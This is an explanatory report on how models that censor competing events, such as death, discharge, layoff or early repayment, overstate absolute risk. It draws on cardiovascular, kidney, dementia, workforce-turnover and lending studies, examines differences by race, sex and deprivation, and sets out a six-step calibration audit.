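The competing event is not always a sign of poor health. In *Lessons learned*, Lucke, Hazard and colleagues (2024) analysed deaths in hospital among 2,675 people admitted to Israeli hospitals with COVID-19 in spring 2020, so discharge was the competing event. In one comparison, the 30-day risk of death was 0.37 when they censored discharges and 0.24 when they accounted for them, a difference equal to 35% of the higher estimate. These figures must describe one of the higher-risk groups, because only 198 of the 2,675 patients (7.4%) had died when the data ended.

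The gap was largest among patients admitted in a moderate or severe condition and almost disappeared among those admitted in a critical condition. Lucke and colleagues attribute this to fewer critical patients going home. Within 30 days, hospitals discharged 86% of moderate or severe patients aged 60 to 79 and 46% of critical patients the same age.

Timing probably mattered too, because 46% is still a large share. A discharge after the last death cannot inflate the estimate, and critical patients in this age group stayed critical for an average of 16 days, so many discharges must have come after most of the deaths.

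When the competing event was discharge, the error was larger for healthier patients, the reverse of the pattern in heart and kidney disease. A group's general health is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error unless one also knows the competing event.

### What predicts the size of the error

The share of people who have a competing event is a much better guide to the size of the error. The table sorts the main results by that share. The Framingham naive estimates come from the formula above, and the diabetes shares are approximated from the numbers of deaths. The kidney failure prediction comes directly from the risk equation.

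| Event of interest and group | Horizon | Competing event | Prediction | Absolute risk | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, under 50 | Over 20 years | 11% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Cardiovascular death, diabetes without albuminuria | 9 years | 16% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Cardiovascular death, diabetes with albuminuria | 9 years | 26% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| Cardiovascular disease, 50 and over | Over 20 years | 26% | 43% | 36% | 16% |
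| Kidney failure, 80 and over | 2 years | 34% | 33% | 26% | 23% |
| Kidney failure, 80 and over | 5 years | 55% | 61% | 36% | 40% |

In every row, the relative overstatement is about half to three quarters of the share of people who have a competing event. When competing events are rare, that share is roughly λ₂t, so the earlier approximation for the overstatement, λ₂t/2, is about half of it. The fraction rises as competing events become more common.

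The share of patients who die of other causes gives a quick check on tools that nobody has tested for this error. About a fifth of British patients aged 75 to 84 died of non-cardiovascular causes during a median of five years. A model that censors those deaths should therefore overstate their cardiovascular risk by roughly 10% to 15% over a similar period, and by more over ten years. For patients aged 25 to 44, the overstatement should be well under 1%.

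The error in percentage points also depends on how common the event of interest is. The kidney equation's five-year error is so large in the oldest patients because more than half of them died first and their average predicted risk was also high, at 61%.

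## What is known about race, ethnicity and deprivation?

The best evidence would come from calculating both the naive estimate and the absolute risk for each racial or deprivation group in the same data. Such comparisons are hard to find in published work on heart disease, kidney failure and dementia. *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* compares the two estimates by age group, and *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* compares them in two whole cohorts.

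The absolute risks of dementia by race are known, but the matching naive estimates are not. *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment*, a 2026 study of five American cohorts, puts the lifetime risk from age 55 at 45% for Black participants and 43% for White participants, a difference well within the margin of error. An earlier version of the study reports that 33% of Black and 29% of White participants died without dementia between the ages of 55 and 85. In the medical studies described earlier, the relative overstatement was about half to three quarters of the share of people who had a competing event. At that rate, a naive model would overstate dementia risk by 17% to 25% for Black participants and by 15% to 22% for White participants. The difference in overstatement between the two groups might be even smaller, because Black participants developed dementia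 about five years earlier, when fewer deaths had occurred.

A similar estimate is possible for heart disease. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) followed 361,778 patients of a Californian health system for an average of eight years. The last column below uses the formula applied earlier to the Framingham groups and counts every recorded death as a competing event.

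| Group | Average age | Cardiovascular disease | Died | Estimated relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 48 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 51 | 5.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| White | 56 | 7.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Black | 53 | 9.0% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The error was tiny in every group and almost the same for Black and White patients, although the Black patients were three years younger. The health system may have missed some deaths, but even with three times as many, the overstatement for Black patients would be under 5%. These patients were fairly young. Differences between racial groups could be larger among older or sicker people, but nobody appears to have measured them in those populations.

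### PREVENT and the Pooled Cohort Equations

Most American evidence on race comes from the replacement of one heart risk calculator by another. The older one, the 2013 Pooled Cohort Equations, predicts the risk of heart attack and stroke over ten years. Its developers used five community studies with 20,338 White and 4,288 Black participants, and fitted separate equations by race and sex (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023, *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*). The equations treat people who die of other causes as censored.

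The American Heart Association released the new calculator, PREVENT, in 2023. It models the hazards of cardiovascular disease and of death from other causes separately, then combines them into an absolute risk over 10 or 30 years. It predicts heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes, and it adds kidney function as a predictor.

PREVENT also drops race. Doctors can instead add a social deprivation index based on the patient's ZIP code. Reddy, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, warn that ZIP codes are crude, citing a Michigan analysis in which ZIP codes placed 49% of people in the wrong municipality. If the remaining predictors do not capture a group's higher death rate, PREVENT has the problem, described earlier, of models that cannot distinguish between groups.

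By the end of 2026, two major American guidelines used PREVENT as their standard tool. The 2025 blood pressure guideline recommends starting drugs based on a ten-year PREVENT risk of 7.5%. The 2026 guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats uses PREVENT in place of the Pooled Cohort Equations. According to Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, this guideline recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and calls it reasonable at 3% to 5%. For people aged 30 to 59 with a lower ten-year risk, a statin is reasonable if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. *Hyperlipidemia* (Carter, 2026), a review for family doctors published in November, still names the Pooled Cohort Equations as well as PREVENT.

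### Who gains and loses a statin recommendation

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new rules to 24,199 participants in a national health survey. The table shows the change in the share of adults aged 30 to 79 who take a statin or qualify for one. The first column covers the strong recommendation, whose threshold moved from a 7.5% risk on the old calculator to 5% on PREVENT. The second adds the weaker recommendations, including the one based on 30-year risk.

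| Group | Strong recommendation only | Weaker recommendations included |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.6 points | +11.6 points |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Switching calculators while keeping the 7.5% threshold would have removed 10.4 million people from the strong recommendation. Lowering the threshold to 5% would have brought back 7.4 million. Diao and colleagues think Black adults lost the most because the old equations gave them a higher baseline risk. Age may also have played a part, because the old rules set no risk threshold for people over 75 and the new ones add 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79. Groups with more people of that age gain more from the change.

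The 30-year criterion accounts for most of the increase in the second column. The treatment of deaths from other causes also matters most for this criterion, because many more people die of them in 30 years than in ten. The survey has no 30-year outcomes, so Diao and colleagues could not check those predictions.

The guideline uses lower thresholds because PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% below the old calculator's, as Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) explains. Lowering the threshold can restore the total number of people treated, but they will not be the same people. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) examined this in primary care patients in Nashville, almost all of whom had scores that included a deprivation index. Among 36,430 patients not on statins, PREVENT cut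 eligibility at the 7.5% threshold by 81.2% for Black patients and 78.2% overall. Compared with the old calculator at 7.5%, PREVENT at 3% raised eligibility by 32.7% for White patients but lowered it by 4.7% for Black patients. It raised eligibility by 53.7% for women and 5.0% for men.

*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* (Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) found a different result when it compared the calculators in 2,853 people with HIV in San Francisco, using a 5% threshold for both. Predicted risk fell further for Black patients than for others, but among those who qualified for a statin under the old equations, 56.8% of Black and 56.9% of White patients no longer did under the new ones. Here too, the share who lose eligibility depends partly on how many people are near the threshold.

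### Why competing deaths explain little of the change

Wright and colleagues give the average ten-year risk under each calculator for all 50,123 of their patients, including those on statins.

| Group | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.5% | 3.6% | 52% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.1% | 1.2% | 43% |
| Aged 70–75 | 18.8% | 8.1% | 57% |
| Women | 5.5% | 3.0% | 45% |
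| Men | 10.9% | 4.7% | 57% |
| Black | 8.5% | 3.8% | 55% |
| White | 7.5% | 3.6% | 52% |

Competing deaths cannot explain a fall this large. If both hazards are constant and cardiovascular disease is fairly rare, the naive estimate is double the absolute risk only when about 80% of people die of something else within the period. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) followed a national survey sample for about 13 years, and 12.4% died of something else. At that death rate, the overstatement would be about 6% of the naive estimate, or half a percentage point of the 3.9-point fall in Nashville.

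The results by age suggest the same conclusion. Very few people in their forties die of other causes within ten years, yet their predicted risk still fell by 43%. The fall was larger at older ages, which would be expected if deaths from other causes contributed, but other differences between the calculators could produce the same pattern.

PREVENT also differs from the old equations in other ways. Its developers used newer records from over three million people. Khan and colleagues note that the old equations can overestimate risk because fewer people now smoke, cholesterol levels have fallen and more people take blood pressure drugs. The predictors changed too. In the San Francisco study, the median risk was 4.3% with the basic version of PREVENT and 3.3% with the full version, which adds deprivation and two laboratory measurements. Both versions account for competing deaths, so the extra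 predictors caused the whole difference.

Comparisons of total cardiovascular risk are complicated by heart failure, which the old equations do not predict. This matters less for statin decisions, because the guideline uses a version of PREVENT that covers only heart attacks and strokes.

To isolate the effect of competing deaths, researchers would need to fit two models with PREVENT's predictors to the same people, one that censors those deaths and one that treats them as competing events. They could then compare how much the predictions change in each racial group. The British QR4 study came close to this with its Model A, although QR4 also had extra predictors.

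### Does it matter what people die of?

PREVENT puts all non-cardiovascular deaths into one category. Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, argue that this could make its predictions inaccurate for some groups. They support this theoretical argument with earlier validation studies but present no new data or tests.

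Different causes of death have different predictors. Smoking and diabetes, which PREVENT includes, help predict cancer deaths. Suicide and overdose are strongly linked to mental illness and deprivation, which PREVENT captures only partly. A model developed where cancer is the main non-cardiovascular cause of death may therefore mispredict who will die of non-cardiovascular causes in a population with many overdoses, suicides and injuries. Harris and colleagues add that ordinary recalibration can't correct this, because it adjusts the cardiovascular predictions without changing how the model's death rate varies with age and time.

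Absolute cardiovascular risk falls as the total rate of competing deaths rises, whatever their causes. This makes it implausible that PREVENT will underestimate risk in groups with many overdose and injury deaths, such as Black patients, veterans and deprived people, as Harris and colleagues predict. Suppose PREVENT is based on yearly rates of 0.02 for heart attacks and 0.01 for other deaths, which give a ten-year risk of 17.3%. If overdoses double the rate of other deaths to 0.02, the true risk falls to 16.5%, so PREVENT overestimates it. PREVENT would underestimate risk only if the rate of other deaths were lower than the one it is based on, but Harris and colleagues say these groups have the highest rates of such deaths.

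The size of the miscalibration is also a problem for this explanation. The calibration slope cited for Black veterans is 1.29, which means roughly that observed risk was 29% higher than predicted. Competing deaths could explain that gap only if PREVENT assumed that about 40% of these veterans die of other causes within ten years and none actually did. Harris and colleagues also suggest that a cancer-heavy mix of deaths may explain why PREVENT overpredicts risk in some Asian groups. But less than 1% of Asian patients in the Californian data died of any cause, far too few to explain an overprediction of about 16%.

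Harris and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise validation studies that use Kaplan–Meier to measure observed risk. This method overstates observed risk most in groups where many people die of other causes, so an accurate model appears to underpredict in those groups. They cite a study of 406,230 patients at Duke University, in which PREVENT seemed to underpredict disease among Black patients, people in deprived areas and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. They do not calculate how much of this apparent underprediction the method explains. For Kaplan–Meier to make a correct prediction look 20% too low, more than a third of the group would have to die of other causes during follow-up.

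They also treat the study by Scheuermann and colleagues as close to a control, but it is a weak test of the theory. They reason that it used competing-risk methods in a population where cancer dominated other deaths, and found only modest miscalibration. Cancer actually caused only a third of the non-cardiovascular deaths (4.1% of the sample died of cancer, and 12.4% of all non-cardiovascular causes). The study also counted only cardiovascular deaths, while PREVENT predicts non-fatal events as well.

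Harris and colleagues accept that their explanation needs testing, and suggest starting by separating cancer deaths from all other competing deaths. That would be worth doing, though the evidence so far does not support the direction of error they expect.

### How well PREVENT fits different groups

Yan and colleagues calculated calibration slopes for each group in their Californian study. A slope above 1 means PREVENT predicted too little disease, and a slope below 1 means it predicted too much.

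| Group | All cardiovascular disease | Heart attack and stroke version |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Hispanic | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| White | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Black | 1.16 | 1.21 |

PREVENT underpredicted the risk of cardiovascular disease as a whole about equally for Black and White patients. The version that guides statin decisions underpredicted more for Black patients, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Broad categories such as "Asian" also hide differences, as the slope for all cardiovascular disease was 0.99 for patients of Indian origin and 0.73 for those of Chinese origin.

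Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025) describes a concern that a calculator without race would underestimate risk for people who face discrimination. The largest American validation, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025), tested this in more than 2.5 million veterans and concluded that PREVENT was accurate, with some variation by race. It describes the slopes as similar across groups, which is hard to reconcile with the slopes of 1.29 for Black veterans and 1.09 overall that Harris and colleagues take from the same study. The old equations did much worse, with a slope of 0.51.

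Deprivation may matter in ways that race and ZIP code don't capture. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, a 2026 study of 1,998 Black and White adults, found that unemployed people's hazard of cardiovascular death was 3.4 times that of others with the same PREVENT score. Poverty, education and home ownership were not as strongly associated with cardiovascular death. Adding unemployment to the model improved its predictions only modestly.

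Good calibration in every group would mean that PREVENT's absolute risks are right, but it would not show how wrong they would have been if the model had treated competing events as censored. It also would not settle whether lower predictions are fair to Black patients, who already receive statins less often than White patients at the same risk.

### Errors in the recorded cause of death

All of these comparisons depend on deaths being correctly recorded as cardiovascular or not. Harris and colleagues note that death certificates contain errors and are more accurate for some causes than others, but they give no figures by race. If the errors differ by race, they could create or hide a gap between groups.

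Suppose that, of 1,000 people in a group, 150 have a cardiovascular event and another 100 die of something else without having had one. The table shows what happens if doctors wrongly attribute one in ten of those 100 deaths to heart disease.

| | Correct records | One in ten other deaths recorded as heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | 15.00% | 16.00% |
| Naive estimate | 15.85% | 16.82% |
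| Relative overstatement (as a share of the naive estimate) | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The recording error raises the absolute risk by one percentage point, slightly more than the effect of censoring the deaths. If it affected only one racial group, that group would seem to have more heart disease than it does, and a well-calibrated model would seem to underpredict its risk. Recording heart deaths as something else would have the opposite effect. The error affects both the naive and the absolute risk estimates, so the relative overstatement hardly changes. Comparing the two estimates within each group is therefore less vulnerable to this error than comparing calibration between groups.

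Missing information can also bias the results. Yan and colleagues knew the cause of death only if the health system had recorded it or the patient died in hospital, and state death records were added to their data only in 2015. If people in one group die at home more often, their cardiovascular deaths are more likely to go uncounted.

When a death is missing altogether, its effect depends on how analysts treat the patient. If they end the record at the last visit, they censor the death, which reintroduces the naive error even in a model designed to avoid it. Scheuermann and colleagues instead assumed that anyone without a matching death record was alive until the end of the study. This assumption does not bias the estimate of absolute risk if the missed death was from another cause, because the person stays in the denominator and never has the event. If the missed death was cardiovascular,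 the estimate is too low.

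## What happens in workforce and lending predictions?

Personnel records resemble medical cohort data. People join on known dates, some resign, and others leave because of a layoff, retirement, disability or death. Employers can fit survival models to these records to predict who will resign and when, then use the predictions to decide whom to hire, train, promote or persuade to stay. *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) describes managers who label each employee every year as a high or low risk of leaving, and proposes a model to direct a company's retention efforts. Liu and Ge explain in *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) that recruiters want similar predictions about people at other firms, because approaching someone who doesn't want to move wastes time.

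### A 30% cut-off for resignation

Suppose two groups of employees resign at the same rate, 0.15 a year. Other exits occur at 0.05 a year in one group and at 0.20 a year in the other, perhaps because its members are older or work in a division that is shrinking. After three years, the groups look like this:

| Group | Resigned | Left for another reason | Still employed | Naive estimate of resignation | Relative overstatement |
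|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer other exits | 33.8% | 11.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% | 6.6% |
| More other exits | 27.9% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 23.1% |

If the employer uses the naive model to turn down applicants whose predicted risk is above 30%, it rejects both groups, although the absolute risk in the second group is below the cut-off. In real groups, risk varies from person to person. If each group has 1,000 members whose resignation rates are spread evenly from 0 to 0.30 a year, the naive model flags 604 people in each. Accurate predictions would flag 569 in the first group and 452 in the second, so the naive model wrongly flags 35 people in the first group and 152 in the second.

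Being flagged as likely to resign harms people if it leads a company to deny them a job or a place on a training course. If the company instead offers flagged employees a promotion to keep them, the group whose members more often leave for reasons other than resignation gets more promotions than its resignation risk justifies.

Resignation risk may also be the wrong quantity to predict for some of these decisions. An employer loses the money it spent on training whether the employee resigns, retires or falls ill. The chance of leaving for any reason is 45.1% in the first group and 65.0% in the second, so an employer who cared only about recovering training costs would prefer the first group, even though its members are more likely to resign. Layoffs complicate this because the employer decides on them, so withholding training from people likely to be laid off penalises them for the company's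 own plans.

### What published models do with other exits

CoxRF (Zhu, Shang and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known turnover models of this kind, combines the Cox model with a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. Jeanselme and colleagues cite it as an example of a model that ignores competing events. Some of the CoxRF researchers later built RFRSF (Jin, Shang and colleagues, 2020), which they trained on job histories from one of China's largest professional networking sites.

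Online job histories make it hard to tell resignations from other exits. Liu and Ge used the profiles of 87,070 people in information technology at 753 companies. Each job entry gives the employer, job title, location and dates, but not the reason for leaving. Liu and Ge count any move to a different company as turnover, so an engineer who is laid off and soon finds another job is counted the same way as one who resigns.

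Their main model, a neural network, avoids the naive error. It predicts whether someone will move within six or twelve months, and anyone who retires in that time counts as not having moved. As long as retired people stay in the data, this gives the absolute risk of a move. Censoring would also matter less over such a short period. Even with other exits at a rate of 0.20 a year, censoring them would overstate a six-month resignation risk by only about 5%.

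Employers' records are more informative. Šmite, Zieris and Damm (2025), in *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding*, analysed Ericsson's Swedish personnel files from 2016 to 2025, which record resignations, layoffs and retirements separately. They censored everyone who left for a reason other than resignation, then drew Kaplan–Meier curves and fitted Cox models.

Šmite and colleagues' main finding avoids this problem because it is a ratio of cause-specific hazards, for which censoring other exits is correct. Between six months and three years after joining, people who started remotely during the pandemic resigned at 1.8 times the rate of those hired before it. Their Kaplan–Meier curves are harder to defend, because the paper describes them as the probability of remaining in the company, but the curves do not count layoffs as departures. Such a curve overstates both how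 many people resign and how many stay. In the example's second group, it would put the share still employed after three years at 63.8%, when only 35.0% are.

Ericsson's yearly resignation rates imply roughly 4,600 resignations over the whole period, but 11,477 periods of employment ended, so more than half probably ended for reasons other than resignation. Some of these may have been internal moves or gaps in the records. The error in the curves is probably smaller than that share suggests, because they cover only people hired since March 2016, few of whom will have reached retirement.

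Two more studies show how much the coding of departures varies. *WELD* (2025), a study of facial expressions at work, predicts turnover for 27 of its participants and counts every departure as the event. *Identifying the determinants of soccer coach turnover by competing risks models* (2026) covers coaches in Italy's top football league and estimates a separate absolute risk for each type of exit, as the resignation models could also do.

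| Study | Event | Layoff or dismissal | Retirement, disability or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šmite and colleagues | Resignation | Censored | Censored |
| Liu and Ge | Move to another company | Counts as the event if a new job follows in time | Counts as no move |
| *WELD* | Any departure | Counts as the event | Counts as the event |
| *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* | Resignation | Out of scope | Retirement out of scope |

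Excluding layoffs and retirements from the data can distort predicted resignation risk more than censoring them. If an analyst deletes the records of everyone who left for another reason and counts resignations among the rest, the three-year risk is 38.1% in the first group and 44.3% in the second. The second figure is 16 points too high, compared with 8 points when the analyst censors those exits. Deletion also reverses the order of the groups, so the one with the lower absolute risk gets the higher prediction.

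### How exits differ by sex

Frederiksen (2008), in *Gender differences in job separation rates and employment stability*, found that women were more likely than men to go from a job into unemployment or out of the labour force, and less likely to go straight to another job. Women left jobs more often than men overall, but not more often than men in similar workplaces.

Hirsch and Schnabel (2010), in *Women Move Differently*, found the same split in destinations among 216,032 full-time workers in western Germany from 2000 to 2002. The last two rows of the table use their figures and the formula applied earlier to the Framingham groups to estimate how much a naive model would overstate the chance of moving to another employer.

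| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to another employer | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Left employment | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Left for either reason | 28.4% | 28.9% |
| Naive estimate of moving to another employer | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Relative overstatement | 6.7% | 5.7% |

As the theory predicts, the overstatement is slightly larger for women, at 1.2 percentage points compared with 1.1 for men. Few decisions would depend on a difference that small.

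Hirsch and Schnabel could not separate resignations from dismissals. They suggest that, roughly, most moves to another employer are resignations and many exits from employment are dismissals. They also left out part-time workers and anyone over 55 at the start. The difference between the sexes could well be larger among part-time workers, and it may have changed since 2002.

In the more recent Ericsson figures, an average of 3.8% of women and 3.5% of men resigned each year from 2016 to 2024. Šmite and colleagues do not break down layoffs and retirements by sex, so the figures cannot show whether a naive model would overstate resignation risk more for women or for men.

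Even a small difference can do harm if employers act on group averages. Hirsch and Schnabel note that firms may give less training and fewer career opportunities to groups they expect to leave sooner. They think this is probably one of the main sources of the gender pay gap.

### Is leaving to care for family a resignation?

Jeanselme and colleagues argue that women have been more likely than men to leave the workforce for caregiving and other "non-voluntary reasons", and that these exits compete with resignation. A model that censors them would then overstate women's resignation risk more than men's. For evidence they cite Frederiksen. That study and the German one both support the claim that women more often leave employment altogether, but neither establishes caregiving as the reason. Frederiksen's main results concern where people went rather than why they left, and the German data contain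 no reliable information on workers' children.

The argument also depends on what counts as a resignation. In most personnel systems, someone who gives notice to look after a parent has resigned. Ericsson sends its exit survey only to people who resign, and "Family / Personal Reasons" is one of the nine reasons they can choose. Many caregiving exits in its data are therefore events of interest.

Suppose women and men both leave for other jobs at 0.15 a year and get laid off at 0.05 a year, and that women also leave for caregiving at 0.05 a year. Over three years, the two definitions give these results:

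| Caregiving exits count as | Group | Naive estimate | Absolute risk | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing events | Women | 36.2% | 31.7% | 12.6% |
| Competing events | Men | 36.2% | 33.8% | 6.6% |
| Resignations | Women | 45.1% | 42.2% | 6.4% |
| Resignations | Men | 36.2% | 33.8% | 6.6% |

Under the first definition, the relative overstatement is about twice as large for women, and an accurate model would give them a lower risk than men. Under the second, the gap in error disappears, but women's true risk of resigning is higher. With a 40% cut-off, an accurate model that accounts for competing events would still flag women and not men. Any objection would have to be to the employer's use of caregiving in the decision, because the predictions would be correct.

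Jeanselme and colleagues use the workforce case as an illustration, but they analysed no employment records and so did not measure the effect. The German figures suggest the effect exists but is small, at least among full-time workers.

### Early repayment and default

Lending has better direct evidence, which concerns default models that code early repayment as censored. *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) measured the effect of this coding in loans from Bondora, an online platform where individuals lend to one another. It audited a published Cox model whose developers had acknowledged that early repayment could be a competing event but had not modelled it as one.

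Among 6,457 loans issued in 2020, the twelve-month risk of default was 22.2% by the naive estimate and 20.0% by the Aalen–Johansen estimate. The difference is 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.4), or about 10% of the naive estimate. If default and early repayment each occurred at a constant rate, this difference would imply that about 18% of the loans were repaid early within the year.

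The table shows the difference for each of the platform's credit ratings, from the safest to the riskiest.

| Rating | Loans | Naive estimate minus absolute risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 176 | 0.2 points | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| A | 114 | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| B | 636 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| C | 1,373 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| D | 1,785 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| E | 2,031 | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
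| F | 342 | 3.9 | 2.6 to 5.3 |

da Silva and Alvares describe the error as rising steadily with credit risk. That is nearly right, although it is larger for A than for B, where the small number of A loans makes the order uncertain.

The error in percentage points would rise from AA to F even if borrowers with every rating repaid early equally often, because over a short period it is roughly proportional to the default rate multiplied by the early repayment rate. Comparing the relative overstatement across ratings would show whether riskier borrowers also repaid early more often, but the audit does not report default risks by rating at twelve months. For AA loans, it reports a naive three-year risk of 17%. If those defaults came at a steady rate, about 6% of the loans would default in the first year, and the relative overstatement would be about 3%, well below the overall 10%. This is weak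 evidence that the safest borrowers also repaid early less often, or later in the year, because it rests on 176 loans and an assumption about timing.

The audit compares two ways of estimating default risk for groups of loans. Da Silva and Alvares note that it does not test the Cox model's predictions for individual borrowers. A Cox model that censors early repayment should have the same tendency, but other errors could add to it or offset it.

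Their formal test passed only narrowly. In July 2026, before analysing the data, they decided to require an overall difference above two points and support from at least three of five ratings. The overall difference was 2.18 points, but the data had seven ratings, three of which met the standard. Requiring the same proportion of seven ratings would have meant five, and the test would have failed. This affects the verdict on their hypothesis more than the evidence for the error, because the confidence interval for every rating lies above zero.

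### Early repayment and race

Credit ratings are not demographic groups, and the Bondora audit has no results by sex or race. Predicting how the error would differ by race requires knowing how often each racial group repays early and how often it defaults.

Borrowers often repay early by refinancing, which is easier for people with good credit and rising property values. If White borrowers refinance more often than Black borrowers, a model that treats refinancing as censoring will tend to overstate White borrowers' default risk by a larger percentage. The group with better access to credit would then have the larger relative error, which is the opposite of the usual concern in lending.

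The error in percentage points can still be larger for the other group. The table gives three hypothetical groups of borrowers over five years.

| Default rate per year | Early repayment rate per year | Naive estimate | Absolute risk | Error in points | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 13.9% | 8.9% | 5.0 | 36% |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 13.9% | 11.0% | 2.9 | 21% |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 25.9% | 20.6% | 5.3 | 20% |

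When two groups default at the same rate, as in the first two rows, the one that repays early more often has the larger error on both measures. The third group repays early half as often as the first but defaults twice as often. Its error is much smaller than the first group's in relative terms but slightly larger in percentage points. A lender that refuses applicants above a fixed predicted risk could therefore wrongly refuse more people in either of these two groups, depending on how many are close to the cut-off.

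## How can the error be found and corrected?

An auditor can find the error by comparing a model's predictions with the absolute risk in each group, if the test data record competing events. Routine checks often miss the error because they also treat competing events as censored.

### Why routine checks miss the error

Suppose a hospital tests the naive heart attack model on 1,000 new people from each of the two groups used earlier. Heart attacks occur at a rate of 0.02 a year in both groups, while deaths from other causes occur at a rate of 0.01 a year in one group and 0.05 in the other. A common test of calibration is the O/E ratio, which is the observed risk divided by the expected risk (the average prediction). A ratio below 1 means the predictions are too high. The table gives the ten-year results for two ways of measuring the observed risk.

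| Group | Average prediction | Observed risk, Kaplan–Meier | O/E | Observed risk, Aalen–Johansen | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mortality | 18.1% | 18.1% | 1.00 | 17.3% | 0.95 |
| Higher mortality | 18.1% | 18.1% | 1.00 | 14.4% | 0.79 |

If the hospital codes deaths as censored, Kaplan–Meier overstates the observed risk by as much as the model overstates the predicted risk, so the model looks calibrated in both groups.

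This happened with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* (Ramspek, Teece and colleagues, 2021) tested the equation on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. The equation's developers had tried a competing-risks model, but judged its predictions to be similar and did not publish it. The table shows the five-year results.

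| Patients | Average prediction | Observed risk, Kaplan–Meier | O/E | Observed risk, Aalen–Johansen | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 41% | 1.00 | 31% | 0.76 |
| Aged 70 and over | 34% | 28% | 0.84 | 19% | 0.57 |

The equation appeared perfectly calibrated overall when checked with Kaplan–Meier. Among older patients, it appeared to overestimate risk by 6 percentage points, but the actual overestimate was 15 points. These figures imply that for patients under 70, the average predicted risk was roughly 54% and the actual risk roughly 52%, so nearly all of the error was among older patients.

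Discrimination hardly changed. The C-index for all patients was 0.829 when Ramspek and colleagues censored deaths and 0.814 when they counted patients who died as never having kidney failure.

Formal calibration tests designed for a single event can also mislead. Alberge and colleagues applied D-calibration to the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which should pass because it is correct on average in large samples. On data from about 1,700 breast cancer patients, the estimate passed in all ten runs for deaths from breast cancer but in only two of ten for deaths from other causes. D-calibration assumes that everyone eventually has the event, which cannot be true of two events that rule each other out. Another test, KM-calibration, compares predictions with Kaplan–Meier, so it tends to penalize correct predictions and favour naive ones.

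### A sound audit

An audit that avoids these problems has six steps:

1. Choose the groups and the prediction horizon in advance. Record when and why each person's follow-up ended, with a separate code for each type of event, and keep people who had a competing event in the data.
2. Calculate the Aalen–Johansen estimate of absolute risk at the horizon in each group.
3. Average the model's predictions for the same people. Report both the O/E ratio and the difference in percentage points, because the two can rank groups differently.
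4. Give a confidence interval for each result, for example by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the people in the group.
5. Compare predicted and observed risk at different levels of predicted risk, especially near any decision threshold.
6. Calculate the naive estimate for each group as well. The gap between it and the Aalen–Johansen estimate shows how much censoring competing events inflates risk. Any remaining error has another cause.

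The measures in steps 2 to 5 come from *Validation of prediction models in the presence of competing risks* (van Geloven, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022), a guide with free data and code. The guide applies them to a whole cohort, but they work the same way within a group.

Step 5 is difficult when some people leave the study early, because nobody knows whether they had the event. One solution is to give each person a pseudo-observation, which measures how much that person contributes to the group's estimated risk. With n people, it is

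n × (risk estimated from everyone) − (n − 1) × (risk estimated without this person).

In the ten-patient clinic, the absolute risk was 30%. Leaving out a patient who had a heart attack lowers it to 2/9, so that patient's pseudo-observation is 10 × 0.3 − 9 × 2/9 = 1. For a patient who died of something else, it is 10 × 0.3 − 9 × 3/9 = 0. These values match the patients' outcomes (1 for a heart attack, 0 for none), but the formula also gives a usable value for someone whose record was censored. The auditor can then plot a smooth curve of pseudo-observations against predictions.

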